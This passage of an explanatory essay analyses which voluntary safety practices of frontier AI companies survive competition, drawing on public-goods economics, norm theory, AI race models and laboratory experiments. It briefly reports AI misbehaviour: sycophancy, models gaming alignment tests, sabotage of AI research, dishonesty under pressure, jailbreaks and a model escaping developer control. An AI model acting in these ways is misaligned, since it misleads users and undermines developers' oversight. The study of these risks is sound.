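# AI companies' voluntary safety practices: which survive competition, and which need collective rules

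## Which safety practices are public goods kept up by norms?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, do some safety work that mostly benefits others, including their competitors. They publish the results of safety tests, give away research and software, train researchers who may later work elsewhere, let outsiders examine their models, and occasionally hold back something they could have sold. Companies started most of these practices without being legally required to. They continue them partly because they benefit from them and partly because other companies, researchers and governments have come to expect them.

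A published test for sycophancy, the habit AI assistants have of telling users what they want to hear, is a good example of a public good, because competitors can run it without having to invent it. In October 2023, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers put their code and test questions online, and two years later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a direct competitor, used them. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports results on "Anthropic's sycophancy evaluation", which gives the model a question along with a wrong hint from the user and measures how often it goes along with the hint. The previous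 model had scored 0.07, and the two versions of the new one scored 0.19 and 0.23. xAI also used MakeMeSay, an OpenAI test in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword.

### Public goods and free riding

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and the provider cannot easily shut anyone out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. The definition applies whether a government or a private firm pays.

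Unlike a public good, what economists call a club good can be limited to members. A hundred people can watch a film in a cinema as easily as ten, but the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket. A private exchange of safety evidence among AI companies would be a club good. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raises this possibility in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) and adds that past attempts proved very difficult.

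The sycophancy test became a public good only when Anthropic put it online, because a company can shut everyone else out of a test by keeping it private. Unlike a streetlight, a published test can lose value through use. If developers train their models on it, a good score stops meaning much. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

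Public goods are vulnerable to free riding, which means enjoying a good without helping to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Bob and Sally would each get a benefit worth 100 from a radio station that costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If only one pays, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each therefore does better by not paying, whatever the other does (100 instead of 25 if the other pays, 0 instead of −50 if the other doesn't). If both are self-interested, neither pays, and they go without a station even though both would have gained by splitting the cost.

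If the station were instead worth 160 to Bob, perhaps because he could advertise his shop on it, he would build it alone and come out 10 ahead. Sally would still free ride, but the station would get built. A company's private return on a safety practice is what the company itself gains from it, such as customers, recruits or lower legal risk, and for a lot of safety work this return is substantial. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example that people wouldn't pay much for a car without working brakes. The paper also warns that companies racing to bring out similar products may still skimp on safety work before release.

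The return on safety investment is weakest when the harm falls on people other than the customer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. One of its examples is an AI system that makes fake intimate images of real people. The price of the product doesn't reflect the harm to the victims.

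### What makes a practice a norm

When the private return from a safety practice is too small to sustain it, a norm can make up some of the difference. A norm is a practice people follow, without a legal duty, because they believe others follow it and expect them to. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) emphasizes that people follow social norms conditionally. "Nobody else pays their dues" is a reasonable excuse for breaking a social norm but not a moral one, which people follow whatever others do. A company whose founders would publish safety results even if no other company did is acting on conviction rather than following a social norm.

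Law differs from norms in that the state writes it down and attaches formal penalties. A practice can move from one category to the other. Companies began publishing safety policies voluntarily in 2023, and California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one.

Some shared practices look like norms but are kept up by self-interest. OpenAI gives the example of USB connectors. A manufacturer that departs from the standard makes a product that won't plug into other devices, so manufacturers follow it without social pressure. Bicchieri calls such practices conventions. A social norm typically requires something that is not in a person's immediate interest, so it comes with informal rewards and punishments such as praise, status, shaming and ostracism.

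xAI got a taste of this in July 2025, when its Grok 4 model was out and no safety report had appeared. Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had called the omission "reckless" and a break from "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs". Marks was appealing to what the other companies do and to what xAI therefore ought to do. He had no law to cite and no power over xAI beyond a post on social media. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date August 20, about five weeks after Fortune's story. That is suggestive, but xAI may have planned to publish it all along.

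A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its abilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 runs to more than 120 pages and has a section on third-party assessments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers topics including forbidden content, health questions and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

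A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have one. Nine of the twelve set ability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards, and eight state conditions under which they would halt development.

### Five practices and who pays for them

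| Practice | Who pays | Who else benefits | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing evaluations | The developer, in staff time, computing and sometimes bad press | Rivals, customers, outside researchers, governments | Reassured customers and a showcase for the model |
| Sharing safety research and tools | The developer that does the work | Anyone who can reuse it | Reputation, recruits, and outside use of tools it relies on itself |
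| Training safety researchers | The sponsor, in stipends, computing and mentors' time | Other employers and readers of the research | An early look at possible staff |
| Admitting outside evaluators | The developer, in access, staff time and the risk of a damaging report | Governments, the public, rivals who read the report | Credibility and early warning of faults |
| Restraint | The developer, in lost time and sales | Everyone a disaster would reach, rivals included | Fewer accidents of its own |

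Companies have mixed motives for every practice in the table, including publishing system cards. Cotra finds that researchers at AI companies read each other's cards and papers to learn how competitors handle practical problems. These publications are their main way to learn this, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally awkward, though they seldom include enough detail to be as useful as they could be. Companies also use the cards to market their models. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that its primary purpose is to set out the model's capabilities. More than half of its 41 pages, placed before the safety results, cover benchmarks of coding, office work, engineering and similar tasks, many of which also rank rival models.

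Tools are similar. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free set of alignment tests that works on any language model, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. Anthropic also tests its own new models with Petri, so it would have needed a similar tool anyway. It later handed the project to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that people would see the results as neutral. Anthropic gave up some control by doing this, but presumably also made any good score for Claude more believable.

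*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares some safety research to the aviation safety information that Boeing and Airbus share, which serves a common interest and gives neither company much of an edge. A company can share such research without losing much to competitors, but it also has little to gain from doing the research in the first place. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research has high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others, so the market probably supplies too little of it.

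Training differs from the other practices because a researcher is not a public good. A researcher can work for only one employer at a time, and that employer can keep the results secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly classes an engineering degree from MIT as a private good, while the benefits of living among educated people go to everyone. The public benefits of a training programme are a larger field and the papers its trainees publish.

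Anthropic's fellowship both trains people for safety work elsewhere and recruits staff for the company. The University of Chicago lists its terms as four months of full-time research, with a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. That comes to roughly $125,000 per fellow, not counting mentors' time. In one early cohort, more than 80% of fellows produced papers. Anthropic says that over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time and that it has supported many others in safety work elsewhere. The programme now also covers topics other than safety. The tracks that USC Viterbi (2026) advertised in September include reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems.

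The public good that outside evaluators provide is the information they publish. An evaluator who reports only to the company provides a private service, though perhaps a useful one. If an evaluator publishes a verdict without the evidence, readers can't judge the work, and Cotra worries that companies could then get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Full disclosure is rarely possible, because developers have trade secrets to protect and evaluators have limited time. A company can therefore gain considerable credibility from an evaluation from which the public learns very little.

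Restraint means not doing something profitable, such as releasing a model or using a training method, for the sake of safety. Cotra writes that by late September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this situation with two competing firms. In the model, the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm has gone beyond what is safe, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A leader that slows down therefore protects its rival as well as itself, but cannot charge the rival for that protection.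 Restraint is the purest public good of the five practices, and probably the most expensive to provide.

### A working test

We can test how much of a practice depends on a norm by asking whether the company would keep it if other developers, safety researchers, journalists and its own staff didn't expect it to. The test assumes that the company still faces the courts and customers who want a product that works. Without this distinction the test would be circular, because a company that fears public criticism also has a selfish reason to avoid it.

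xAI blocks harmful outputs from Grok 4.1 with filters that reject requests involving biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. In its tests, the filter missed 3% of plain requests for restricted biology and none of those for restricted chemistry. These filters make other people safer, but no norm is needed to explain them. xAI would almost certainly keep them even if no other company had them, because a model that helped with such requests would embarrass the company, drive away business customers and attract prosecutors.

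The sycophancy score roughly tripled from one Grok model to the next, and xAI printed the two figures side by side in its model card, where The Decoder and Gizmodo found them. In the same card, xAI disclosed that the refusal results in its earlier cards were wrong because it had mistakenly run only the English prompts. It seems unlikely that either admission persuaded anyone to buy Grok. xAI may get some credit for candour, and someone there may believe in disclosure, in which case it would continue for as long as that person had a say. Otherwise, these disclosures would probably be among the first to be dropped if nobody were looking for them.

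Only the part of a practice that exceeds the private return depends on the norm. In the radio example, the station is worth 100 to Bob and costs 150, so other people's expectations have to supply the missing 50. Without such expectations, companies would still publish system cards, because buyers would want to know what a model can do, but the cards would leave out some unfavorable results. The card for Grok 4.6 still includes some. xAI reported that the model complied with 3.9% of the prompts in one set of jailbreaks, up from 1.5% for its predecessor, and that its rate of dishonesty under pressure had risen from 0.67% to 1.90%. For sycophancy, though, xAI had by then switched to an internal test, which outsiders cannot run. The unfavorable results take up a few lines in a 41-page document, and anyone who only counted how many companies publish system cards would not notice if they were removed.

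## Why do companies follow such norms, and when does competition break them?

A company that loses money on a safety practice needs some other reason to keep it. The founders and staff may want to do the work for its own sake, and staff can threaten to leave if it stops. Researchers elsewhere may think less of a company that drops a practice its rivals keep. A company may also be willing to do its share as long as the others do theirs. Competition weakens some of these motives more than others.

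### What holds a norm up

Economists often treat companies as if they cared only about profit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) mostly do the same in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, but they don't find this assumption plausible, because the people who run, fund and work for companies care about what their products do to others. They also warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help make them so.

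Staff at frontier developers seem to care about safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 of them signed a letter urging the US government to support work on the tools needed to slow frontier development. However, signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

Staff can put pressure on a company by threatening to resign, because few people can build a frontier model and rivals are eager to hire them. But they can use that pressure for any goal, not only safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within days. They could make that threat because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Similarly, a researcher who wants to leave because their company dropped a safety practice needs an employer that still follows it. Once every frontier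 developer has dropped the practice, leaving in protest means leaving the field, and fewer people will do that.

Similarly, a company's reputation depends on what other companies do. Samuel Marks could accuse xAI of breaking with industry practice only because the other companies shared a practice.

Resignations and reputation therefore both depend on conditional cooperation, the willingness to contribute as long as enough others do. Many people cooperate this way in laboratory experiments, and the idea is central to Bicchieri's account of norms as conditional preferences. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of a 2006 book, Bicchieri notes that some people comply only if they also believe others might punish them. People who stop believing that enough others comply go back to acting selfishly.

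People differ in how many others must follow a norm before they will follow it too, and they act on what they believe about the others, whether or not it is true. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour may last after most people have stopped following them, because nobody sees the violations, and then decay very quickly once the violations become known. A lot of safety work is private in this sense. Anyone can check whether a company has published a system card, but outsiders can't easily find out whether the testers had two months or one week.

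People also avoid situations in which a norm would apply to them. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and expect a favour in return. If the norm is to publish a system card with every new model, a company could avoid it by calling a new model a minor update.

### A norm among five companies

Suppose five companies each decide whether to publish thorough safety tests. Publishing costs a company 9 and gives each of the five companies, including itself, a benefit of 4. The total benefit is 20, but the company that publishes receives only 4 of it and so loses 5. If all five publish, each receives 20 and ends up 11 ahead after subtracting its cost. If none of them publish, they all get nothing.

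Now suppose that a company that complies also earns approval, worth 3 for each other company that complies. If *k* others comply, complying is worth 4 + 3*k*, and a company complies if that is at least the cost. At a cost of 9, a company complies if two others do (4 + 6 = 10) but not if only one does (4 + 3 = 7). The norm survives if two of the five companies defect, because each of the remaining three still has two complying rivals. If a third defects, the last two have only one complying rival each, so they stop complying too.

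If competition raises the cost to 14, a company gains from complying only if all four others comply (4 + 12 = 16, while three would give it only 13), so a single defector now ends the norm. At a cost of 17, the norm fails even if everyone starts out complying, because a company can get at most 16 from complying. Each contribution would still have given the group a net gain of 3.

| Cost of contributing | Complying rivals each company needs | Defectors the norm survives |
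|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | None | Any number |
| Over 4, up to 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Over 7, up to 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Over 10, up to 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Over 13, up to 16 | 4 | None |
| Over 16, under 20 | No number is enough | The norm fails, although the group would gain from it |

When the cost rises from 9 to 14, all five companies still comply, but the norm would now collapse if even one defected, whereas before it could survive two defections. Counting the companies that comply doesn't reveal this change.

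A collapsed norm is also hard to restore. If it collapses at a cost of 14 and the cost later falls back to 9, no company will start again on its own, because contributing alone is worth only 4. Two companies could restart it if their founders' convictions made the work worth an extra 5 to them. Each would then contribute at a cost of 9 whatever the others did, and the remaining three would join once those two were complying. At a cost of 14, though, even those two would each contribute only if two other companies did, so they couldn't sustain the norm by themselves.

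The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that all five companies are equally important and their conduct is perfectly visible. In practice, a defection by the market leader would probably do more damage than one by a company that few people watch. The row of the table also depends on the practice. Training programmes, which offset part of their cost by attracting recruits, are likely to be near the top, and delaying a profitable model near the bottom.

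### How competition spreads conduct people disapprove of

Competition can also reduce what a company is willing to pay for good conduct, which has the same effect as raising the cost. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) explains how. Suppose a factory owner dislikes child labour and will give up some profit to avoid it. Shleifer treats this preference like any other good that people buy more of as they get richer. If a competitor hires children, who are cheaper, and cuts its prices, the owner has to match those prices and earns less. The owner then becomes less willing to give up profit to avoid child labour, even though nobody has become greedier.

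The argument applies to conduct that saves money, as Shleifer shows with two kinds of bribe. A firm that bribes an official to reduce its taxes can undercut honest firms, which then come under pressure to bribe too, and neither party has a reason to report the bribe. A firm that has to bribe an official for a permit it was entitled to anyway has higher costs and a reason to complain. (Competition among officials for lucrative posts can spread both kinds.) For AI companies, this suggests that competition threatens lengthy testing before release much more than it threatens filters for requests about chemical weapons, because cutting the testing gets a product out sooner, while removing the filters saves little.

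Shleifer's example of companies that used creative accounting during the technology bubble is probably the closest parallel to the AI industry. Young firms such as Amazon funded their operations by selling shares. Creative accounting raised the share price and made capital cheaper, and Shleifer argues that some firms might not have survived without it. A frontier developer that depends on investors' money has a similar problem if a less careful rival can show investors a better model sooner.

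Shleifer also gives reasons competition may not have this effect. Persuasion and protest work better on firms with rents, meaning profits above what they need to stay in business. Nike earns rents from its brand, so protesters can shame it out of using child labour, but a subcontractor with no margin can't afford to stop. Competition also makes societies richer in the long run, and richer people will pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through governments that enforce rules. Shleifer thinks their views of what is ethical tend to improve as well.

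Shleifer is less confident that customers will correct the problem themselves. In the short run, people want cheaper shoes and mostly don't care who makes them, and a firm that waits for public opinion to change may go out of business first. The optimistic argument is about whole societies growing richer over decades, so it gives little reason to expect a norm to survive the next few model releases. Shleifer's paper explains a mechanism through examples and doesn't measure how often it operates.

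### Models of AI races

AI companies that skimp on safety mainly save time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model of this. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus caution wins, and its level of caution is the probability that its AI is safe. More caution therefore makes a team less likely to win but makes winning worth more.

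If no team knows how skilled anyone is, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. Here *n* is the number of teams, μ is how much skill matters compared with caution, and *e* is enmity, which runs from 0 for a team that doesn't mind a rival winning to 1 for a team that finds it as bad as a disaster. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

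In this model, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams with full enmity learn how skilled they both are, because a leader that sees a rival close behind becomes less cautious to stay ahead. These results depend on a single race with one winner, in which each team chooses its level of caution once. Caution is also only a handicap in the model, since no team can attract customers by being safe.

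Askell and colleagues apply the same concern to ordinary companies. Take two companies that can each develop AI responsibly or cut corners. For either of them, call the payoff *a* if both are responsible, *b* if only it is, *c* if only its rival is, and *d* if neither is. If it believes that its rival will be responsible with probability *p*, being responsible pays when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

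Raising trust (*p*) helps, as does raising the payoffs from responsibility (*a* and *b*) or lowering the payoffs from cutting corners (*c* and *d*). But if cutting corners has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, no amount of trust is enough, just as full compliance couldn't preserve the norm at a cost of 17. Laws, liability or peer pressure would first have to change the payoffs. Once trust can make a difference, it tends to reinforce itself, and a company that visibly trusts its rival less gives the rival reason to trust it less too.

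This argument assumes that coming first is valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from speed too, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. Companies also cooperate more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly, but very rapid progress in AI could leave them few further chances to reward or punish each other.

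*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares forcing companies to do more safety work with getting them to slow down together. In its scenario, three companies each spend 50% of their computing power on making AI more capable, 5% on safety and the rest on serving customers. At this speed, AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that makes each company spend 25% on safety lowers the risk only to 53.6%, because the companies respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. If they also agree to move at the speed that is best for them as a group, the same safety share lowers the risk to 4.1%.

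AI companies race because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates and stands to win business by arriving first. In Gan's calibration, a racing company would accept a month's delay only if it reduced risk by 33 times as much as the three companies would require if they decided together. Restraint by one company alone also achieves little. If it slows to the speed that is best for the three together, its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same restraint by all three would bring.

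The 4.1% figure is of limited use because reaching it requires something close to a halt. Even with safety spending left at 5%, the jointly best speed reduces the risk to about 6%, but it cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power and stretches the 18 months to 69. If a common rule can delay progress by at most a year, the risk is 47%, not very far below the risk under the safety rule with no agreement on speed. The safety rule may also work better in practice than in the model. The model leaves income from customers out of the companies' payoffs, so under the rule they stop serving customers altogether to free up computing power for research, which no real company would do.

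Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose to spend 50% on research, which makes the speed of the race an input to the model. If the starting risk is 25%, the jointly best speed still reduces it to 3.8%, but racing reduces safety much less than in the main case. The general point that safety work alone leaves the incentive to race in place is more credible than any of the percentages. Gan applies this point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. Gan expects the accord not to slow the race because it lets each company choose its own speed.

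*Cooperating against Catastrophe* asks when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without any rule. A company that slows down alone loses the profit from its own progress. If both slow down, each still loses that profit but avoids the damage its rival's progress would have done to it. Slowing down together therefore costs a company less than slowing down alone, so at some levels of risk a company will slow down if its rival does and race if its rival races.

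The boundaries of this range depend on three quantities. Let α be how strongly a company's own progress raises its profit, β how strongly its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* how fast safety improves as a fraction of the companies' top speed. If the effective rate of disaster from racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a safe pace. Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable but permanent racing isn't. Between these boundaries, both are stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If the effective rate is 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to keep both companies racing, even though both would be better off if they slowed down together.

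In part of this middle range, pacing lasts only if the companies find out about each other's progress quickly enough. A company that speeds up in secret builds a lead before its rival can respond, and the lead grows the longer it keeps new AI models hidden. Openness therefore helps here, whereas it made matters worse in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The results differ because the teams in that older model choose once and can't react to what they later learn. Frontier developers release several AI models a year and watch each other closely, so the newer assumption that companies can react fits them better, except perhaps for a company that believes it is about to win for good.

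The newer model also assumes, for simplicity, that there are only two companies, that they agree about the risk, and that safety improves at a fixed rate whatever they do. If they disagreed, a company that thought the rate of disaster was 0.4 would presumably race however worried its rival was. The companies in the model also count only their own lost profits, so a risk too low to slow them down could still be far too high for everyone else.

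### The case for a race to the top

The formal models by Armstrong and colleagues, by Gan, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* all leave out customers who pay for safety. Anthropic has long argued that competition can produce a "race to the top", in which a company that does well by being careful forces its rivals to be careful too.

A hospital or bank has good reasons to pay more for a model that doesn't leak records or make up facts. Askell and colleagues set out the standard economic argument that customers who can tell how safe a product is will avoid an unsafe one or pay less for it. Its maker also risks lawsuits, stricter regulation and damage to its reputation, so rushing out a bad product is bad for business. OpenAI similarly points out that airlines benefit commercially when governments are vigilant about safety, because people who trust planes buy tickets.

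A leading company can also make good conduct easier for the others. Once it has published a test, its rivals can use it, as xAI did with Anthropic's sycophancy test, and customers and journalists can ask those that don't use it why not. If this lowers the cost in the five-company example from 9 to 6, each company needs only one complying rival, and the norm survives even if three companies defect. If customers instead pay an extra 5 for the practice, companies will adopt it without a norm. Twelve companies had safety frameworks by 2025, and these seem to have spread partly by imitation.

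Money also helps. By Shleifer's reasoning, a company with loyal customers and healthy profits can pay for safety work that would put a struggling one out of business. People who care about safety should therefore want careful companies to succeed commercially, and perhaps should build such companies themselves.

This case is convincing when customers suffer the harm and can foresee it. It is much weaker for an engineered disease or a model that escapes its developer's control, because most of the victims wouldn't be customers. Askell and colleagues also doubt that customers can judge the safety of complex models. Rivals are likely to copy easy, visible practices, such as publishing a policy, before they copy a costly delay.

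A company that enters the AI race to lead by example also adds a competitor. In Gan's main calibration, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan's companies are identical, so the model leaves out any benefit from the standards a careful newcomer sets. But those standards would have to reduce risk a lot to offset the 22-point increase from adding a third company.

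### What evidence would tell the two views apart

Under both views, most companies will publish system cards and safety frameworks while doing so has little effect on their business, so a better test is whether they keep practices that slow them down or lose them sales. One example is Anthropic's promise to pause development unilaterally, which it dropped in February 2026.

When one company drops a safety practice, its rivals' reactions can help show whether competition weakens norms or creates a race to the top. If competition weakens norms, the others should soon drop the practice too, and some may cite the first company as their reason. Some safety frameworks allow this openly through competitor clauses, which let a company weaken or withhold safeguards depending on what rivals do. If there is a race to the top, the others should keep the practice, advertise it and win customers from the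 company that dropped it. Contracts would be better evidence of such customer gains than surveys, because a buyer who says that safety matters may still choose the cheapest model.

If competition is the problem, the same company should also test for less time and publish less detailed system cards when a rival is a few weeks behind than when it has a comfortable lead. If Shleifer's argument is right, a company will cut safety work when money is tight and restore it when profits recover. If companies with large profits cut just as quickly, a shortage of money is probably not the explanation.

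Other causes can look like either pattern. A company may drop a test because it has found a better one, or publish a framework because it expects a law to require one next year. Researchers would therefore need to know what replaced a dropped practice and when the company decided on the change. For work that outsiders can't see, such as how many weeks testers had with a model before its release, they would need the company's internal records.

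## What happened to similar norms in experiments and other industries?

Outsiders rarely learn what a company would do if its rivals did less. In a laboratory, researchers can ask people directly and pay them according to their answers. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) describes such an experiment with 44 students in Zurich. Each student was placed in an anonymous group of four and given 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Each token in the project earned every member 0.4 tokens, so the group received 1.6 but the contributor got back only 0.4. The students filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. One randomly chosen member of each group then had to contribute the amount given in their table. They played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

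Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and most gave somewhat less. Thirteen students gave nothing however much the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about ten tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

This bias would reduce cooperation over time even in a group without free riders. If everyone contributes 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, a group that starts at 10 tokens each is down to 1.3 by the tenth round. In the five-company example, a company either complied or didn't, but a real norm could shrink more gradually, with each company testing slightly less thoroughly than it thinks its rivals do while all of them still publish system cards. The experiment is weak evidence of what a board of directors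 will do, because its participants were 44 students who earned about $21 each.

### Cooperation with and without punishment

Cooperation usually decays when people play this game repeatedly. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) tested whether punishment could prevent this. In the experiment, 112 students played ten rounds of the ordinary game and ten rounds in which they could also pay to reduce each other's earnings. Each punishment point took away 10% of what the other person had earned in that round. One point cost one token, and ten cost 30. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others changed groups every round.

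| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Students in the changing groups punished others, mostly people who had given less than the rest. A purely selfish student would never have done this, because punishing cost tokens and the benefits went to strangers. In the fixed groups, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to take away about two-thirds of their earnings for the round. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of students in fixed groups contributed everything they had, while in the last round without it, 53% of the same students contributed nothing.

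Students in the main sessions without punishment saw only their group's total, so the improvement might have come from seeing who gave what. But Fehr and Gächter also ran two sessions in which students saw each person's contribution and couldn't punish, and contributions were no higher than when students saw only the total. This suggests that publishing which AI companies run which tests will probably do little unless somebody is able and willing to penalize companies with poor records.

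Companies also find it harder to punish each other than students do. The students punished out of anger, immediately and for a known price. The nearest equivalent for an AI company is to criticize a rival publicly, as Samuel Marks of Anthropic did with xAI. Readers may discount such criticism because the critic works for a competitor.

### Does competition make people behave worse?

These games have no customers or prices. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling and Weber (2013) built a laboratory market with six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders. Each product was worth 50 to its buyer. Sellers could make a harmful version for free or a harmless one for 10. Each sale of the harmful version took 60 from a bystander. If everyone were selfish, only the harmful version would sell.

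About 45% of the products sold were harmless, and this share held steady as participants gained experience. Buyers paid extra for the harmless version, but less than its full additional cost of 10, so they shared that cost with the sellers. When the researchers added sellers, prices fell, but the share of harmless products rose slightly. Bartling and Weber suggest that lower prices left buyers with more money to spend on protecting bystanders. Shleifer's optimistic argument is similar, although Shleifer expected the effect to take decades.

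*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015), the published version, adds a comparison between Switzerland and China. Participants in the two countries showed equal concern for others outside the market, but harmful products were significantly more common in the Chinese markets. Similar values can therefore lead to different market conduct, perhaps because people expect different things of each other. A later experiment, which let participants discuss the issue before trading and so learn what others thought, supports this explanation. Bartling told the University of Zurich that the discussion raised the share of harmless products in both countries, to nearly 50% in China.

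However, the original market protected careful sellers in ways the AI industry doesn't. Each seller could sell only one product per round, so a careless one could never take over the market. All players also started every round with 100 units, so nobody went bankrupt. Even with these protections, more than half of the products sold harmed a bystander.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. In one by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, people were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they were trading in a market than when they decided alone. To find out how much such results depend on an experiment's design, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (*Competition and moral behavior*, 2023) invited research teams to independently design tests of whether competition affects moral behavior, then ran 45 of the designs online with 18,123 participants. In one design, people reported their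 scores on a puzzle, and those in the competitive version won a bonus if they reported a higher score than a rival. In another, people competed at positioning sliders on a screen and then chose how much of a small sum to give to charity.

Huber and colleagues pooled the 45 designs and found that competition made behaviour worse by about 0.085 standard deviations, a tiny effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person under competition behaved about as well as someone at the 47th percentile without it.

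After allowing for chance, the effects of the different designs had a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the pooled effect. This implies that competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. A researcher who ran a randomly chosen design could expect a result between −0.48 and +0.31. In the half of the designs that other teams rated more highly, the evidence that competition worsened behaviour was too weak to meet even the researchers' looser standard.

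Huber and colleagues also checked whether results differed when bad behaviour could help a participant win, the feature most like cutting corners in an AI race. They found no clear difference, but had too few experimental designs to rule one out.

These experiments don't clearly show that competition makes people much less moral. But Shleifer's argument and the models of AI races don't depend on people's values changing, and participants in a short online experiment with strangers don't risk going out of business.

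### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry tried to raise its standards without punishing anyone, through a programme called Responsible Care. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation everywhere. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, dates the programme to 1989 and describes it as a response to the public's poor opinion of the industry. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000. Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

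Members of the industry's main trade association had to commit to the programme's principles and six codes of practice, which covered pollution, accidents inside the plant, transport, workers' health, emergency planning with neighbours and the safety of products after sale. The association's nearly 200 members made about 90% of the country's basic chemicals. But until 2002 the programme didn't require outside certification, and a member that performed badly faced no penalty.

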